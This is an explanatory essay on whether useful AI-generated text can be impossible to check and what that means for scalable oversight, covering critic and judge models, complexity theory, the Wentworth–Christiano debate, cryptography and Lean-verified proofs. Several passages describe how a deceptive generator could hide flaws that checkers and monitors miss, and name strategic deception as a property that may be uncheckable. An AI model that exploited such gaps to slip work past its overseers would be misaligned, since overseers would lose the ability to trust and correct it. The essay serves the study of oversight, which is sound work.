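# Whether useful AI-generated text can be impossible to check, and what that means for models that oversee other models

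## What it means to check a text

Checking AI-generated text means establishing whether it is true, or whether it does what the user asked for. This is routine for much of what language models produce. A programmer runs the code, and a lawyer looks up the cited case. Long mathematical arguments, business plans and forecasts are harder to check. As models take on work that their users could not do themselves, those users receive text they have no obvious way to assess. The question is whether a text can be useful even if no available method can check it, and how far anyone can then rely on one model to judge another's work.

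The *generator* is the model or person that produces the text, and the *checker* is the person, program or model that decides whether to accept it. To *verify* a text is to establish that it has a stated property, such as being true. To *analyse* it is to work out what it says and why it works. A checker can do either without the other. For example, a checker can verify a factorisation by multiplying the two proposed factors and getting the original number, without learning how anyone found them. A reader can analyse a report on bird counts by following every sentence, and still be unable to tell whether anyone counted the birds.

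A text is *useful* if a person who relies on it ends up better off than they would have been without it. A text can be useful without being verified, as when a correct diagnosis helps a patient even though no second doctor confirms it. But before acting on the diagnosis, the patient may have no way to tell it from a wrong one that reads just as well.

Whether a text can be checked depends on the checker's time, knowledge and tools, and on whether the author is available for questions. Time alone can decide the matter. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* considers AI systems that carry out a great many actions. Given enough time, a human would understand any one of them, but giving them all that much attention would be too expensive. For very subtle actions, the essay adds, there is no difference between "too expensive" and "impossible", because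 inspecting a single one would use up more than the project's whole budget.

The checker's tools matter as much. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but a computer can confirm a proposed pair in a split second. Checking the pair with pencil and paper would take about a million single-digit multiplications. A text's author can also help by supplying a *certificate*, extra material that lets a weaker checker confirm the answer. For example, proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but someone who has done it can provide a certificate of primality that others can verify quickly. People disagree about how common such gaps between finding and checking are.

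### Five cases

A solved sudoku contains everything the checker needs. The checker confirms that the original clues are still in place and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes holds the digits 1 to 9 once. These checks are short and don't require knowing how the solver got there, but they show only that the grid is a solution. If the setter also claims that it is the only solution, the checker has to rule out every alternative, and the finished grid doesn't help with that. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* notes that proving no solution exists is typically harder than proving one does, though a certificate can sometimes prove that none exists.

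An English speaker who asks for a letter in Hungarian but cannot read Hungarian lacks knowledge that other readers have. He can compare the names, dates and figures with the original. He can also ask another program to translate the letter back, but either program might have caused a mismatch, and the second might correct a mistake by the first and so hide it. A bilingual colleague would be able to tell him in minutes whether the letter matches the original.

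A chess endgame tablebase is a database that holds the result, with perfect play on both sides, of every position with a given set of pieces. According to ChessOK's *Welcome to the online 7-man tablebases*, the tables that a Moscow State University supercomputer calculated in 2012 give exact evaluations for all positions with up to seven pieces, more than 500 trillion of them. Their longest forced mate takes 549 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). Marc Bourzutschky, who computed many of the eight-piece endings, notes that White begins this win by promoting a pawn after six moves, and that the hard part is the ending that follows. He prefers to count the moves until the material on the board changes. The longest solution he had found with eight pieces was 584 moves. For seven pieces, Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*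 gives 1,034 half-moves, or 517 moves.

The certainty comes from the way programs build the table. They start from every checkmate with the given pieces and work backwards. They mark each position in which White can move to a checkmate, then each position in which every Black move leads to a marked one, and so on until no new positions turn up. A separate program can then test the entries against one another. If a position is labelled "mate in 549", for example, White must have a move after which every Black reply leads to mate in 548 or fewer. None of this requires a plan or a reason, and a grandmaster who plays through the moves may understand them no better than a beginner, so the win is verified but unanalysed. The printed list of 549 moves shows only one way the game could go. A reader can confirm that those moves are legal and end in mate, but needs the table, which in its original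 form filled about 140 terabytes, to confirm that Black had no better defence. Whether the position counts as a win also depends on the rules used. Tournament rules let a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the proof does not establish a win in a tournament.

Suppose next that a model forecasts in 2026 that most new cars sold in India in 2040 will be electric. A checker can test the arithmetic and look up the sales data behind the forecast, but no expert or tool can yet determine whether the forecast is correct. If the forecast is a probability, say 70%, even the outcome in 2040 will not show whether that probability was right, because either outcome is compatible with it.

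Waiting may not help at all in checking a moral or strategic recommendation. Suppose a model advises a government to accept slower growth to benefit people born a century from now. One checker measures success by the income of people alive today, and another gives future people equal weight. Both can know every relevant fact, make no mistakes, and still reach opposite verdicts because they lack an agreed standard. They can verify parts of the text, such as its figures or, if the text states its aim, whether the conclusion follows from it, but they can't verify that the aim is the right one.

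### Tasks with and without a determinate answer

A theoretical paper from July 2026 offers a more formal way to sort such cases. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, starts from the prompt X, the correct output Y, and context that bears on Y but is absent from the prompt. The entropy H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain the correct output is before anyone sees the prompt. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty which the prompt removes. Their ratio is the task's "reliability ceiling":

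R = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

What remains divides in two:

1 − R = δᵣ + δᵤ

Here δᵣ is the share of the uncertainty that further information, such as a missing document or a medical test result, could remove, and δᵤ is the share that depends on matters with no fixed value, such as a reader's taste. For example, a task with four equally likely correct outputs has two bits of uncertainty. If the prompt narrows them to two, one bit remains and R is one half. If a phone call to the client would settle the remaining choice, δᵣ is one half and δᵤ is zero. If the choice is purely a matter of taste, the values swap.

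Majumdar calls a task *fully verifiable* when both terms are zero, as in formal proofs, arithmetic and completely specified code. A task is *ideally verifiable* when only δᵣ is above zero, as in factual questions and medical diagnosis, where someone could obtain the missing information. It is *unverifiable* when δᵤ is above zero, as in creative writing and open-ended advice. A task with many right answers can still be verifiable. Thousands of different programs may meet one specification, for example, and Majumdar treats them as equivalent. A task is unverifiable when the set of acceptable answers changes with the person judging them. A verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt and output accepts one fixed set of answers, so it must disagree with some of those judges. Majumdar uses this to prove that no such verifier can be perfectly accurate on an unverifiable task.

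The proof covers the government's dilemma only if the dispute has no determinate answer, but people also disagree about questions that have one. A philosopher who thinks there are moral facts would say that the two checkers lack knowledge, and would move the case into the ideally verifiable group. The forecast is also hard to classify, because Majumdar's resolvable context is information that already exists, and the sales figures for 2040 do not exist yet.

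The three groups resemble classes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Majumdar compares fully verifiable tasks to P, the problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and ideally verifiable tasks to NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently once it has a certificate. The missing context corresponds to the certificate. The resemblance is structural and, in Majumdar's words, "not a formal equivalence", since a fully verifiable task has a determinate answer that may still be intractable to compute. For example, the value of every chess position follows from the rules, so by this definition the endgame was always fully verifiable, yet nobody could confirm the 549-move win before a supercomputer had built the table. Majumdar's groups classify tasks by whether there is a fixed answer to check against. They don't address whether a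 particular checker can reach that answer, which is often the harder question in overseeing AI systems.

### Wrong answers accepted, right answers refused

Outside cases like the sudoku, checkers make two kinds of mistake. An editor reviewing translated contracts makes a *false acceptance* if she passes a clause from which the translator has dropped the word "not". She makes a *false rejection* if she sends back a correct clause because the phrasing struck her as odd. An editor who rejects everything never makes a false acceptance, but she is of no use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that grew out of a research seminar, calls the balance between the two errors "appropriate reliance", which means stepping in when the output is wrong and trusting the system when it works well.

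A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 answers and 20% of them are wrong. The checker catches 90% of the wrong answers and passes 95% of the right ones. Of the 200 wrong answers, 20 get through. Of the 800 right answers, 760 do. The user therefore receives 780 accepted answers, of which about 2.6% are wrong, against 20% with no check at all. Now let the checker catch only half of the wrong answers. A hundred get through, the accepted pile grows to 860, and about 11.6% of it is wrong. In general, if w is the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers that the checker catches and p the share of right answers that it passes, the wrong share of the accepted pile is

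w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)p]

The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends as much on the generator's error rate as on the checker's skill. If the better checker is given harder tasks, on which half the answers are wrong, 9.5% of the answers it accepts will be wrong, even if it checks as accurately as before. In practice it would probably check less accurately, since tasks the generator gets wrong tend to be hard to check too. Nothing marks the errors it accepts, and because they looked right to this checker the first time, it may well accept them again on a second look.

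### Models that oversee other models

When there is too much text for people to check, or the text is too difficult for them, developers can have models do some of the checking. Research on this is called *scalable oversight*. Its methods are meant to let a limited checker supervise systems whose work it could not do, or fully judge, unaided. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists it among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The abstract uses the phrase "scalable supervision" for the problem of an objective that is "too expensive to evaluate frequently".

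The emphasis has since moved from the scarcity of human oversight to the overseer's ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents the 2016 idea of making good use of limited human oversight in training alongside Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition of the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes less capable systems overseeing more capable ones. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between a generator and its checker. Common ways to bridge it are to give the weaker overseer more computing power or to have several highly capable systems debate one another, but the Singapore document warns that these might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from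 Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

A model can do three different jobs in overseeing another. One is that of a *critic model*, which points out flaws in an output and leaves the decision to someone else, usually a person. The alignment researcher Jan Leike explained the reason for wanting critic models in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. AI progress lets models do harder tasks, but it does not let humans reliably evaluate harder ones. Leike expects training on human ratings to start failing when the tasks become too hard for humans to evaluate reliably, unless AI helps them.

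A model can also act as a *judge model*, giving a verdict or score that determines whether an output is accepted or stopped. A person reading the output may notice a flaw that a critic missed, but if nobody reviews a judge's verdicts, a flaw it misses results in a false acceptance.

The remaining job is to supply the training signal, the feedback from which another model learns. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write down principles and a model uses them to give feedback on outputs. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this can partially substitute for continuous human judgment. A mistake does more harm here than in the other two jobs, because wrongly passing an answer in training rewards the generator for producing more answers of that kind, whereas a judge that makes the same error lets one bad answer through.

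## Whether checking a text is easier than producing it

Plans for overseeing AI models often rest on the idea that judging work takes less effort or skill than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike states the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His example is a large code base written by a language model. People are not good at finding all the bugs in it, but if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can tell much more easily whether it is real. If the principle held for all the text that matters, a weaker checker could supervise a stronger generator. The best-known support for the principle comes from complexity theory, but that support applies to fewer cases than people often suppose.

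### Exam timetables and the class NP

Suppose a school wants to fit 60 exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are 3⁶⁰ possible timetables, about 4 × 10²⁸, and nobody knows a method that always finds a valid one quickly, however many exams there are. To check a finished timetable, someone only has to confirm that any two exams that share a student are in different slots, which takes at most 1,770 comparisons.

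Complexity theory makes this contrast precise. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can answer in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. In symbols, a problem is in NP if there are a polynomial-time checking program V and a polynomial p such that, for every input x,

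the answer for x is "yes" ⟺ some certificate y of length at most p(|x|) makes V(x, y) accept

where |x| is the length of x. For the school, x is the list of exams with the pairs that clash, y is a valid timetable, and V is the pair-by-pair check.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. It is an open question whether every problem in NP is also in P. If it is, a program could find the school's timetable in polynomial time as well as check it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), most researchers suspect that the problems in NP that seem hard really are hard, but decades of effort had not produced a proof.

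The definition guarantees certificates only for the answer "yes". Suppose the school's computer reports that no valid timetable exists. There may be a short reason, such as four exams that all clash with one another and so cannot fit into three slots. But in general, nobody knows of a short certificate for "no". The same is true of a claim that a timetable is the only valid one, as with the sudoku.

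Even if P and NP differ, that is only limited evidence that checking text is easier than producing it. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so, as the alignment researcher John Wentworth has pointed out, the usual intuition amounts to saying that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. He thinks everyday experience has the same bias, because people mostly delegate work whose results they can check, which is the easiest work to outsource and profit from. AI may add to the bias if Jason Wei's "verifier's law" is right that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Someone who generalizes from sudokus, timetables and working code to all text is relying on a sample that heavily over-represents checkable problems.

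Recent results bear on how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one within NP. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The hypothesis is that any method for solving a problem called 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Solving 3-SAT means setting each variable in a list to "true" or "false" so that a list of conditions, each involving three variables, is satisfied. Rewriting the exam problem as 3-SAT takes only three variables for each exam, so a faster method for 3-SAT gives a faster method for the exam problem.

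OpenAI's claimed method takes subexponential time, which can still grow faster than any polynomial, as 2^√n does. At n = 900, 2^√n is 2³⁰, about a billion, while 2ⁿ has 271 digits. The claim therefore leaves P versus NP open, but if it is correct, finding solutions takes less time than most of the field had assumed. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic has also announced a refutation of the hypothesis, and that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, a long-time sceptic, felt vindicated. No outside expert had validated OpenAI's proof when the company announced it.

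A month later the two companies published separate proofs that finding is hard in a related setting. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the result as the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It states that some polynomials are fairly easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently by arithmetic. It does not imply that P and NP differ. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Varun Kanade of Oxford, in RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, thought such a proof would probably need new approaches. A proof of P ≠ NP would not answer Wentworth's objection, because it would compare finding with checking only for problems whose solutions are easy to check.

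### Programs that halt

Wentworth gives an example in which producing a text is easier than checking it. A program *halts* if it eventually stops instead of running forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one line that prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

To prove this, suppose someone offers a program H and claims that it correctly outputs "halts" or "does not halt" for any program. A sceptic then writes a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of H's output. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "does not halt", D stops at once. Either way H is wrong about D, and the sceptic can do the same to any other candidate for H. Computer scientists call such a problem *undecidable*.

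Wentworth's comparison is a little lopsided. The writer has to produce only one program that halts and can choose an easy one, whereas the checker has a harder job because it must handle any program that somebody else picks. If both had to answer the same question about the same program, checking could never be harder than solving, because the checker could always solve the problem from scratch.

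Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the checker can reject work that is hard to check. He imagines asking for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. The builder could easily make a 12-inch pile. If the builder delivers one of 6.0000001 inches, checking it would require very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means for a pile of sand, but the customer can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, suppose someone asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches the theorems of arithmetic for a contradiction and stops when it finds one. The customer can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts, without settling whether arithmetic is consistent.

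Wentworth answered that this works less well if the author wants to deceive the checker. Such an author will look for cases that fool the checker's sense of what is obvious, and the checker won't send those back.

A small program shows how this could happen. It sets x to 1, subtracts 0.1 repeatedly, and stops only when x is exactly 0. Computers usually store numbers in binary, which cannot represent 0.1 exactly. In standard double-precision arithmetic, ten subtractions leave x at about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, the next takes it below zero, and the program never stops. A reader who accepts any program that seems obviously to halt could easily accept this one, because it appears to stop after ten subtractions.

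The example supports Wentworth, since nothing about the program looks borderline. It also fits another of Christiano's replies, that people who fall for such a trick will usually see the mistake once someone points it out. He said that a security hole that was still hard to confirm after someone had described it would be much stronger evidence against him. As a partial test, he had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. He found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly when given the explanation.

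Wentworth doubted that the lack of stronger examples showed much, because people would mostly fail to notice any that existed. He also took the unreliability of juries as a sign that an ordinary person can hear a lawyer point out the flaw in an argument and still be unable to confirm it. Another participant objected that jurors may have misunderstood or ignored the court's instructions. Christiano thought researchers could search for examples more systematically, by looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. In software, they could also test a claim directly. If nobody can follow Alice's argument that a program has a security hole, she can prove it by breaking in.

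The contest entries are short programs by human authors, so they are weak evidence about code from a much more capable model. They are also evidence only about how hard it is to confirm a flaw that someone has already found. Pointing to a bug in line 40 proves that the bug exists, but there is usually no comparable proof that a program has no more bugs. A user who fixes every fault that a model reports will end up with better code, but won't know whether any faults are left.

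### What a demand for certificates gives up

Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but people can still prove that a particular program halts. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly divides one by the other and keeps the remainder. Each remainder is a whole number smaller than the one before, and none can be less than zero, so the method must stop. A checker can require such a proof with every program and reject any program without one. It would also reject the subtraction program, because no one could prove that x reaches zero under the computer's actual rules of arithmetic.

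Every program that halts has a certificate, because a complete record of its run proves that it halts, though the record may be too long for anyone to read. But whatever sound system of certificates the checker adopts, some programs that run forever will lack one. If they all had one, a computer could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching through all possible certificates in order. Eventually either the program would stop or a certificate would turn up, but Turing proved that no computer can decide this for every program.

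The demand also excludes some programs that do halt. Suppose the checker accepts only programs that come with a certificate that they halt on every input, and the certificates are never wrong. For simplicity, let the programs take a whole number and output a whole number. A computer can list all the accepted programs as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Now define a new program by

d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1

The program d halts on every input, because each pₙ does. But its output differs from p₁'s on input 1, from p₂'s on input 2, and so on, so no accepted program does what d does. The same argument shows that the list leaves out a useful program, one that can run any accepted program on any input. If that program were on the list, a programmer could obtain d by having it run pₙ on n and adding one to the result.

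Few users will ever need d. Someone who worries that a program won't stop can set a time limit and lose only the runs that would have taken longer. In ordinary work, demanding proof causes other problems. It takes work to write a proof and to state precisely what it should establish. A lot of useful text also comes from people who could not prove it. A mechanic with thirty years' experience may listen to an engine, say that the fuel pump is failing, and be right nine times out of ten. A customer who insists on proof will reject all the correct diagnoses along with the wrong ones.

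Demanding certificates therefore eliminates false acceptances but causes false rejections. The loss depends on how much of a generator's useful output comes with reasons that a checker can follow to the end. It is small for a program that sorts a list, but may be most of the value for medical advice.

### Refrigerators, contractors' code and physics

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, applies the argument to the things in his own house. He claims that if he picked one at random and researched it in depth, he would usually find problems that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. He gives the example of a desk, chair and screen that put the neck at an awkward angle. The user adjusts without thinking, feels sore hours later, and has to work out why. Since buyers don't notice such faults in the shop, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

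Choosing a refrigerator is harder still. Wentworth wants to know which one is best for him by his own long-term values, but he has no idea how to write down a test that the best refrigerator would pass. Even a certificate such as a mathematical proof from an AI would not help, because he could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right. A commenter on the post objected that choosing a refrigerator is not a problem in the sense of complexity theory, because nobody has stated it formally. The objection is fair, and it means that classes such as NP don't apply here. But the buyer's task is no easier, because he lacks a precise statement of what he wants, and more computing power won't supply one.

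Wentworth's example of a contractor's code is closer to the work people now give to AI. The customer wants to know whether the code does what he wants and whether it has security holes. In principle, he could check both with formal verification tools, which compare code against a precise specification. But Wentworth argues that, in practice, writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code, and that a security expert would distrust the tool's assumptions. He has a similar worry about a biology paper. A reader can look for signs of invented data or statistical manipulation, but the paper alone does not contain enough information to show whether the result is correct.

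Christiano is more optimistic. In an earlier response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that people could not check an AI's most consequential proposals, he gave examples from several fields. He thinks a mediocre researcher in theoretical computer science, the field he knows best, can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. In physics, it is much easier to see that general relativity explains the known observations than to invent the theory, and easier to check how the Large Hadron Collider supports a given claim than to design and build the collider. Someone who receives a new computer chip can run experiments on it.

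In his examples, the checker usually has more than the text to work with. He says that judging software is easier than writing it if the checker can use the program and get clear explanations and good tests from the author. He accepts that recognising a good result in machine learning takes more data than a paper typically contains, such as independent replications or the code. Wentworth says something similar about the biology paper. Much of the disagreement is about what information the checker has.

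Wentworth also thinks that non-experts often don't know what to ask. A client can confirm that a program runs without realising he should also ask whether another programmer could modify it later. He may check everything he can think of and still miss what matters most.

Several commenters on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* thought that it misstated Christiano's view. One wrote that Christiano claims that checking is easier than producing, while Wentworth had attacked the claim that checking is easy. On this reading, a refrigerator's hidden faults count against Christiano only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the faults, and almost no buyer could build one. Another commenter said that Christiano thinks it is hard to judge whether someone is good at their job.

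The comparative claim is enough to justify buying the refrigerator, since even a flawed one keeps food cold and the buyer could not have made it himself. Wentworth worries about cases in which one undetected fault can be fatal. If an AI system needs a certain property to be safe, and nobody can check for it, then being able to check all its other properties does not make the system safe to use. His examples of such properties include the absence of strategic deception.

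Christiano himself explains that hidden faults are hard to find because an attacker can concentrate on one place, while a defender has to cover everything. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, its author has hidden a flaw in one chosen at random, and a reviewer has time to examine 500 closely. Even if she recognises the flaw whenever she sees it, her chance of finding it is 5%. If the author does the same in 20 programs and she reviews each in the same way, her chance of finding at least one flaw is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

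Christiano argues that delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching fraud. That is reasonable when the overseer can respond to the first detection and the flaws that got through do limited damage. It is not enough if a single flaw could destroy a bank's records. A second model that points to suspicious functions, as in Leike's example, would considerably improve the reviewer's odds of catching flaws, but only the ones it points to.

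Honest authors can make hidden errors too. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found an error. Kempe's argument showed only that five colours are enough. Heawood's objection was much easier to confirm than to find.

### Random strings and ciphertexts

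All of these disputes are about texts that a better checker, or the same checker with more time, might be able to assess. There are also useful texts that a given checker provably cannot assess.

A long random string makes a good secret key, because nobody can guess it. *Kolmogorov complexity* is one way to make "random" precise. The complexity K(s) of a string s of zeros and ones is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints s. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a string with no pattern has high complexity because the program has to contain more or less the whole string.

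Nearly all strings are of the patternless kind. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A program that compresses one of them by more than 10 bits has at most n − 11 bits, and the number of programs that short is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of a given length have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself. Someone who tosses a fair coin a million times can therefore be more than 99.9% confident that the complexity of the result is at least 999,990 bits.

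Gregory Chaitin showed that there is a limit to how much complexity can be proved for any particular string. For any sound formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules that proves only true statements, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove K(s) > L for any string s. Suppose a program goes through all the system's proofs in order until it finds one showing that K(s) > L for some string s, and then prints s. The program needs a fixed number of bits, c, for the axioms and the search procedure, plus about log₂ L bits for the number L. If c is 10,000 and L is 11,000, the program has about 10,014 bits. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that had been proved to need a program of more than 11,000 bits, even though this program is shorter. The proved statement would then be false, and the system proves only true statements, so there is no such proof.

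With those numbers, almost every million-bit string has a complexity close to a million, but the system cannot prove that any particular one has a complexity above 11,000. Stronger axioms raise this limit but do not remove it. Low complexity, however, can be verified by anyone who knows a short description of the string, by running the description and checking that it produces the string.

A key's security, however, depends on how its owner made it and who else has seen it, and the string contains no record of either. A random-looking string from a published table may have high complexity and still be worthless as a key, because an attacker can look it up. The owner can be confident in his key without proving anything about the string, because he watched the coin flips that produced it.

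An encrypted message can carry ordinary content and still be unreadable to outsiders. In a *one-time pad*, the sender and the recipient share a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. With letters, the sender numbers A to Z from 0 to 25 and adds the key to the message letter by letter, starting again at A after Z. The key QEDBJF turns ATTACK into QXWBLP. But if the key had been NTRXYM, the same ciphertext would have meant DEFEND. For each of the 308,915,776 possible strings of six letters, exactly one key yields QXWBLP. Since every key is equally likely, an outsider can learn only the message's length from the ciphertext, however much computing power they have. The recipient recovers the message by subtracting the key. Results in cryptography also limit what a filter with much less computing power than a model can detect in that model's output.

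Strictly speaking, then, a useful text can be impossible for a given checker to assess, but this settles very little about oversight. A supervisor who receives a coded message such as QXWBLP knows that he can't read it, so he can refuse it or ask for the key. If he suspects a random string, he can easily replace it with one of his own, because one random string works as well as another. He can't so easily replace a medical diagnosis or a bridge design, whose value depends on its content being right. These texts are also readable, so a supervisor may believe he has understood one and approve it despite a mistake.

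### Checkers that never make a false claim

One response to hidden mistakes is to look for a checker that makes none, and that says "don't know" when it is unsure. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a limit on such systems. They consider an AI system that either answers a question or abstains, and they define three properties:

- The system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain as often as it likes.
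- The system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- The system is an *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that no system can have all three. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, the later version of the paper, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which fit the definitions better. "Safe" here concerns harm only insofar as false claims cause it.

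The proof uses the same method as Turing's. Let A be the system, and give it the task of determining whether programs halt. In the simplest version, A always produces an output, and always the same one for the same program. Now write a program G that runs A on G's own text, then loops forever if A outputs that G halts, and halts at once otherwise. If A is safe, it cannot output that G halts, because G would then loop forever and the output would be false. So A outputs something else, and G halts. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can therefore give a short proof that G halts, but A can never output that answer. Since a human can solve a problem that A cannot, A is not an AGI under the definition. The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or sometimes run forever.

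Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding routes through a network. For any size T, they construct a routing problem in which a short proof shows that there is no route, but a safe and trusted system must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. They also extend the result to other properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever enters a state that someone has labelled harmful, for systems that always finish and do not enter such states themselves.

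The human's advantage comes from self-reference and need not reflect any greater insight. Suppose Anna never says anything false, and consider the sentence "Anna will never assert this sentence." If she asserted it, it would be false, so she can't assert it, and everyone who trusts her can see that it is true. Developers could train a new version of A to handle G, but somebody could then write a similar program about the new version. A different system could also prove that G halts by assuming that A is safe, but somebody could write a similar program about that system too.

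How much this matters for oversight depends on the definitions. Safety here means no errors at all, which no human reviewer achieves. The main theorem doesn't cover systems that are allowed a few errors, although Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems whose stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. For any such system that always finishes, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet the system always abstains on it.

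The human can prove that G halts only by assuming that A is safe. If A is unsafe and outputs that G halts, G runs forever and the human's conclusion is false. People who have only seen A perform well have good evidence that G halts, but not a proof.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, guaranteeing only that the system must abstain on at least one problem. The two researchers note that it might still solve a vast number of interesting ones. A company that used A to screen ordinary software might never come across a program like G. If it did, A would decline to approve the program, and the company would go without one harmless program.

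## Machine-checked proofs and the mathematics of 2026

Mathematicians already have programs that check a proof line by line and accept a theorem only if every step follows from fixed rules. These programs almost never accept a false claim. In 2026, AI laboratories used them to support proofs that no outside mathematician had yet followed from beginning to end.

Most of them used Lean, a language and proof checker that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013. *Formalisation* means rewriting a mathematical statement or proof in a language, such as Lean, that a program can check. When an AI model does the rewriting, mathematicians call it autoformalisation.

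### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose a student wants to show that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. She first writes the claim in Lean:

`theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1`

The line names the theorem, introduces a real number x, states the assumption that x is at least −1, and gives the conclusion after the last colon. Lean's library defines every symbol in it, including the real numbers.

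Then she supplies a proof. The polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, so the product is not negative. In Lean, each step must be justified by a rule or an earlier theorem. People rarely write out every step. They use small programs, called tactics, to fill in the routine ones. An AI model can also write the whole proof.

Finally, a part of Lean called the *kernel* checks that each step of the finished proof obeys the rules and that the result is exactly the theorem on the first line. The kernel is small enough for programmers to inspect closely. The tactics and the model don't have to be reliable, because the kernel will reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it.

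An author can get around this by writing `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, or by adding the claim itself as a new axiom. Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, so a reader can check that the list contains no `sorry` and no axioms beyond the three standard ones. A bug in the kernel could also let an invalid proof through, so people can check important proofs with other kernels written by different programmers.

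A formal proof is therefore a very strong certificate. An ordinary computer can check it even if the generator is far more capable than anyone who reads the result. But a published result usually consists of a theorem and proof in prose and another theorem and proof in Lean. The kernel checks only the Lean proof against the Lean theorem. It doesn't check whether the Lean theorem states the same thing as the prose theorem, or whether the prose proof works. The prose proof may be wrong even if the two theorems match and the Lean proof is valid.

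### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that has constant density and cannot be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force, such as gravity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether motion that starts smooth always stays smooth.

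On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations does not always keep flowing smoothly. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal model found a way to apply a smooth force to a fluid at rest so that it forms a vortex. The vortex gets narrower and faster until its speed grows without bound in a finite time, although its energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents running the model reached the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

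Much of the approach came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method of stacking infinitely many smooth solutions into one that blows up. The combined force from those solutions was not smooth enough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions, and OpenAI's model overcame that obstacle.

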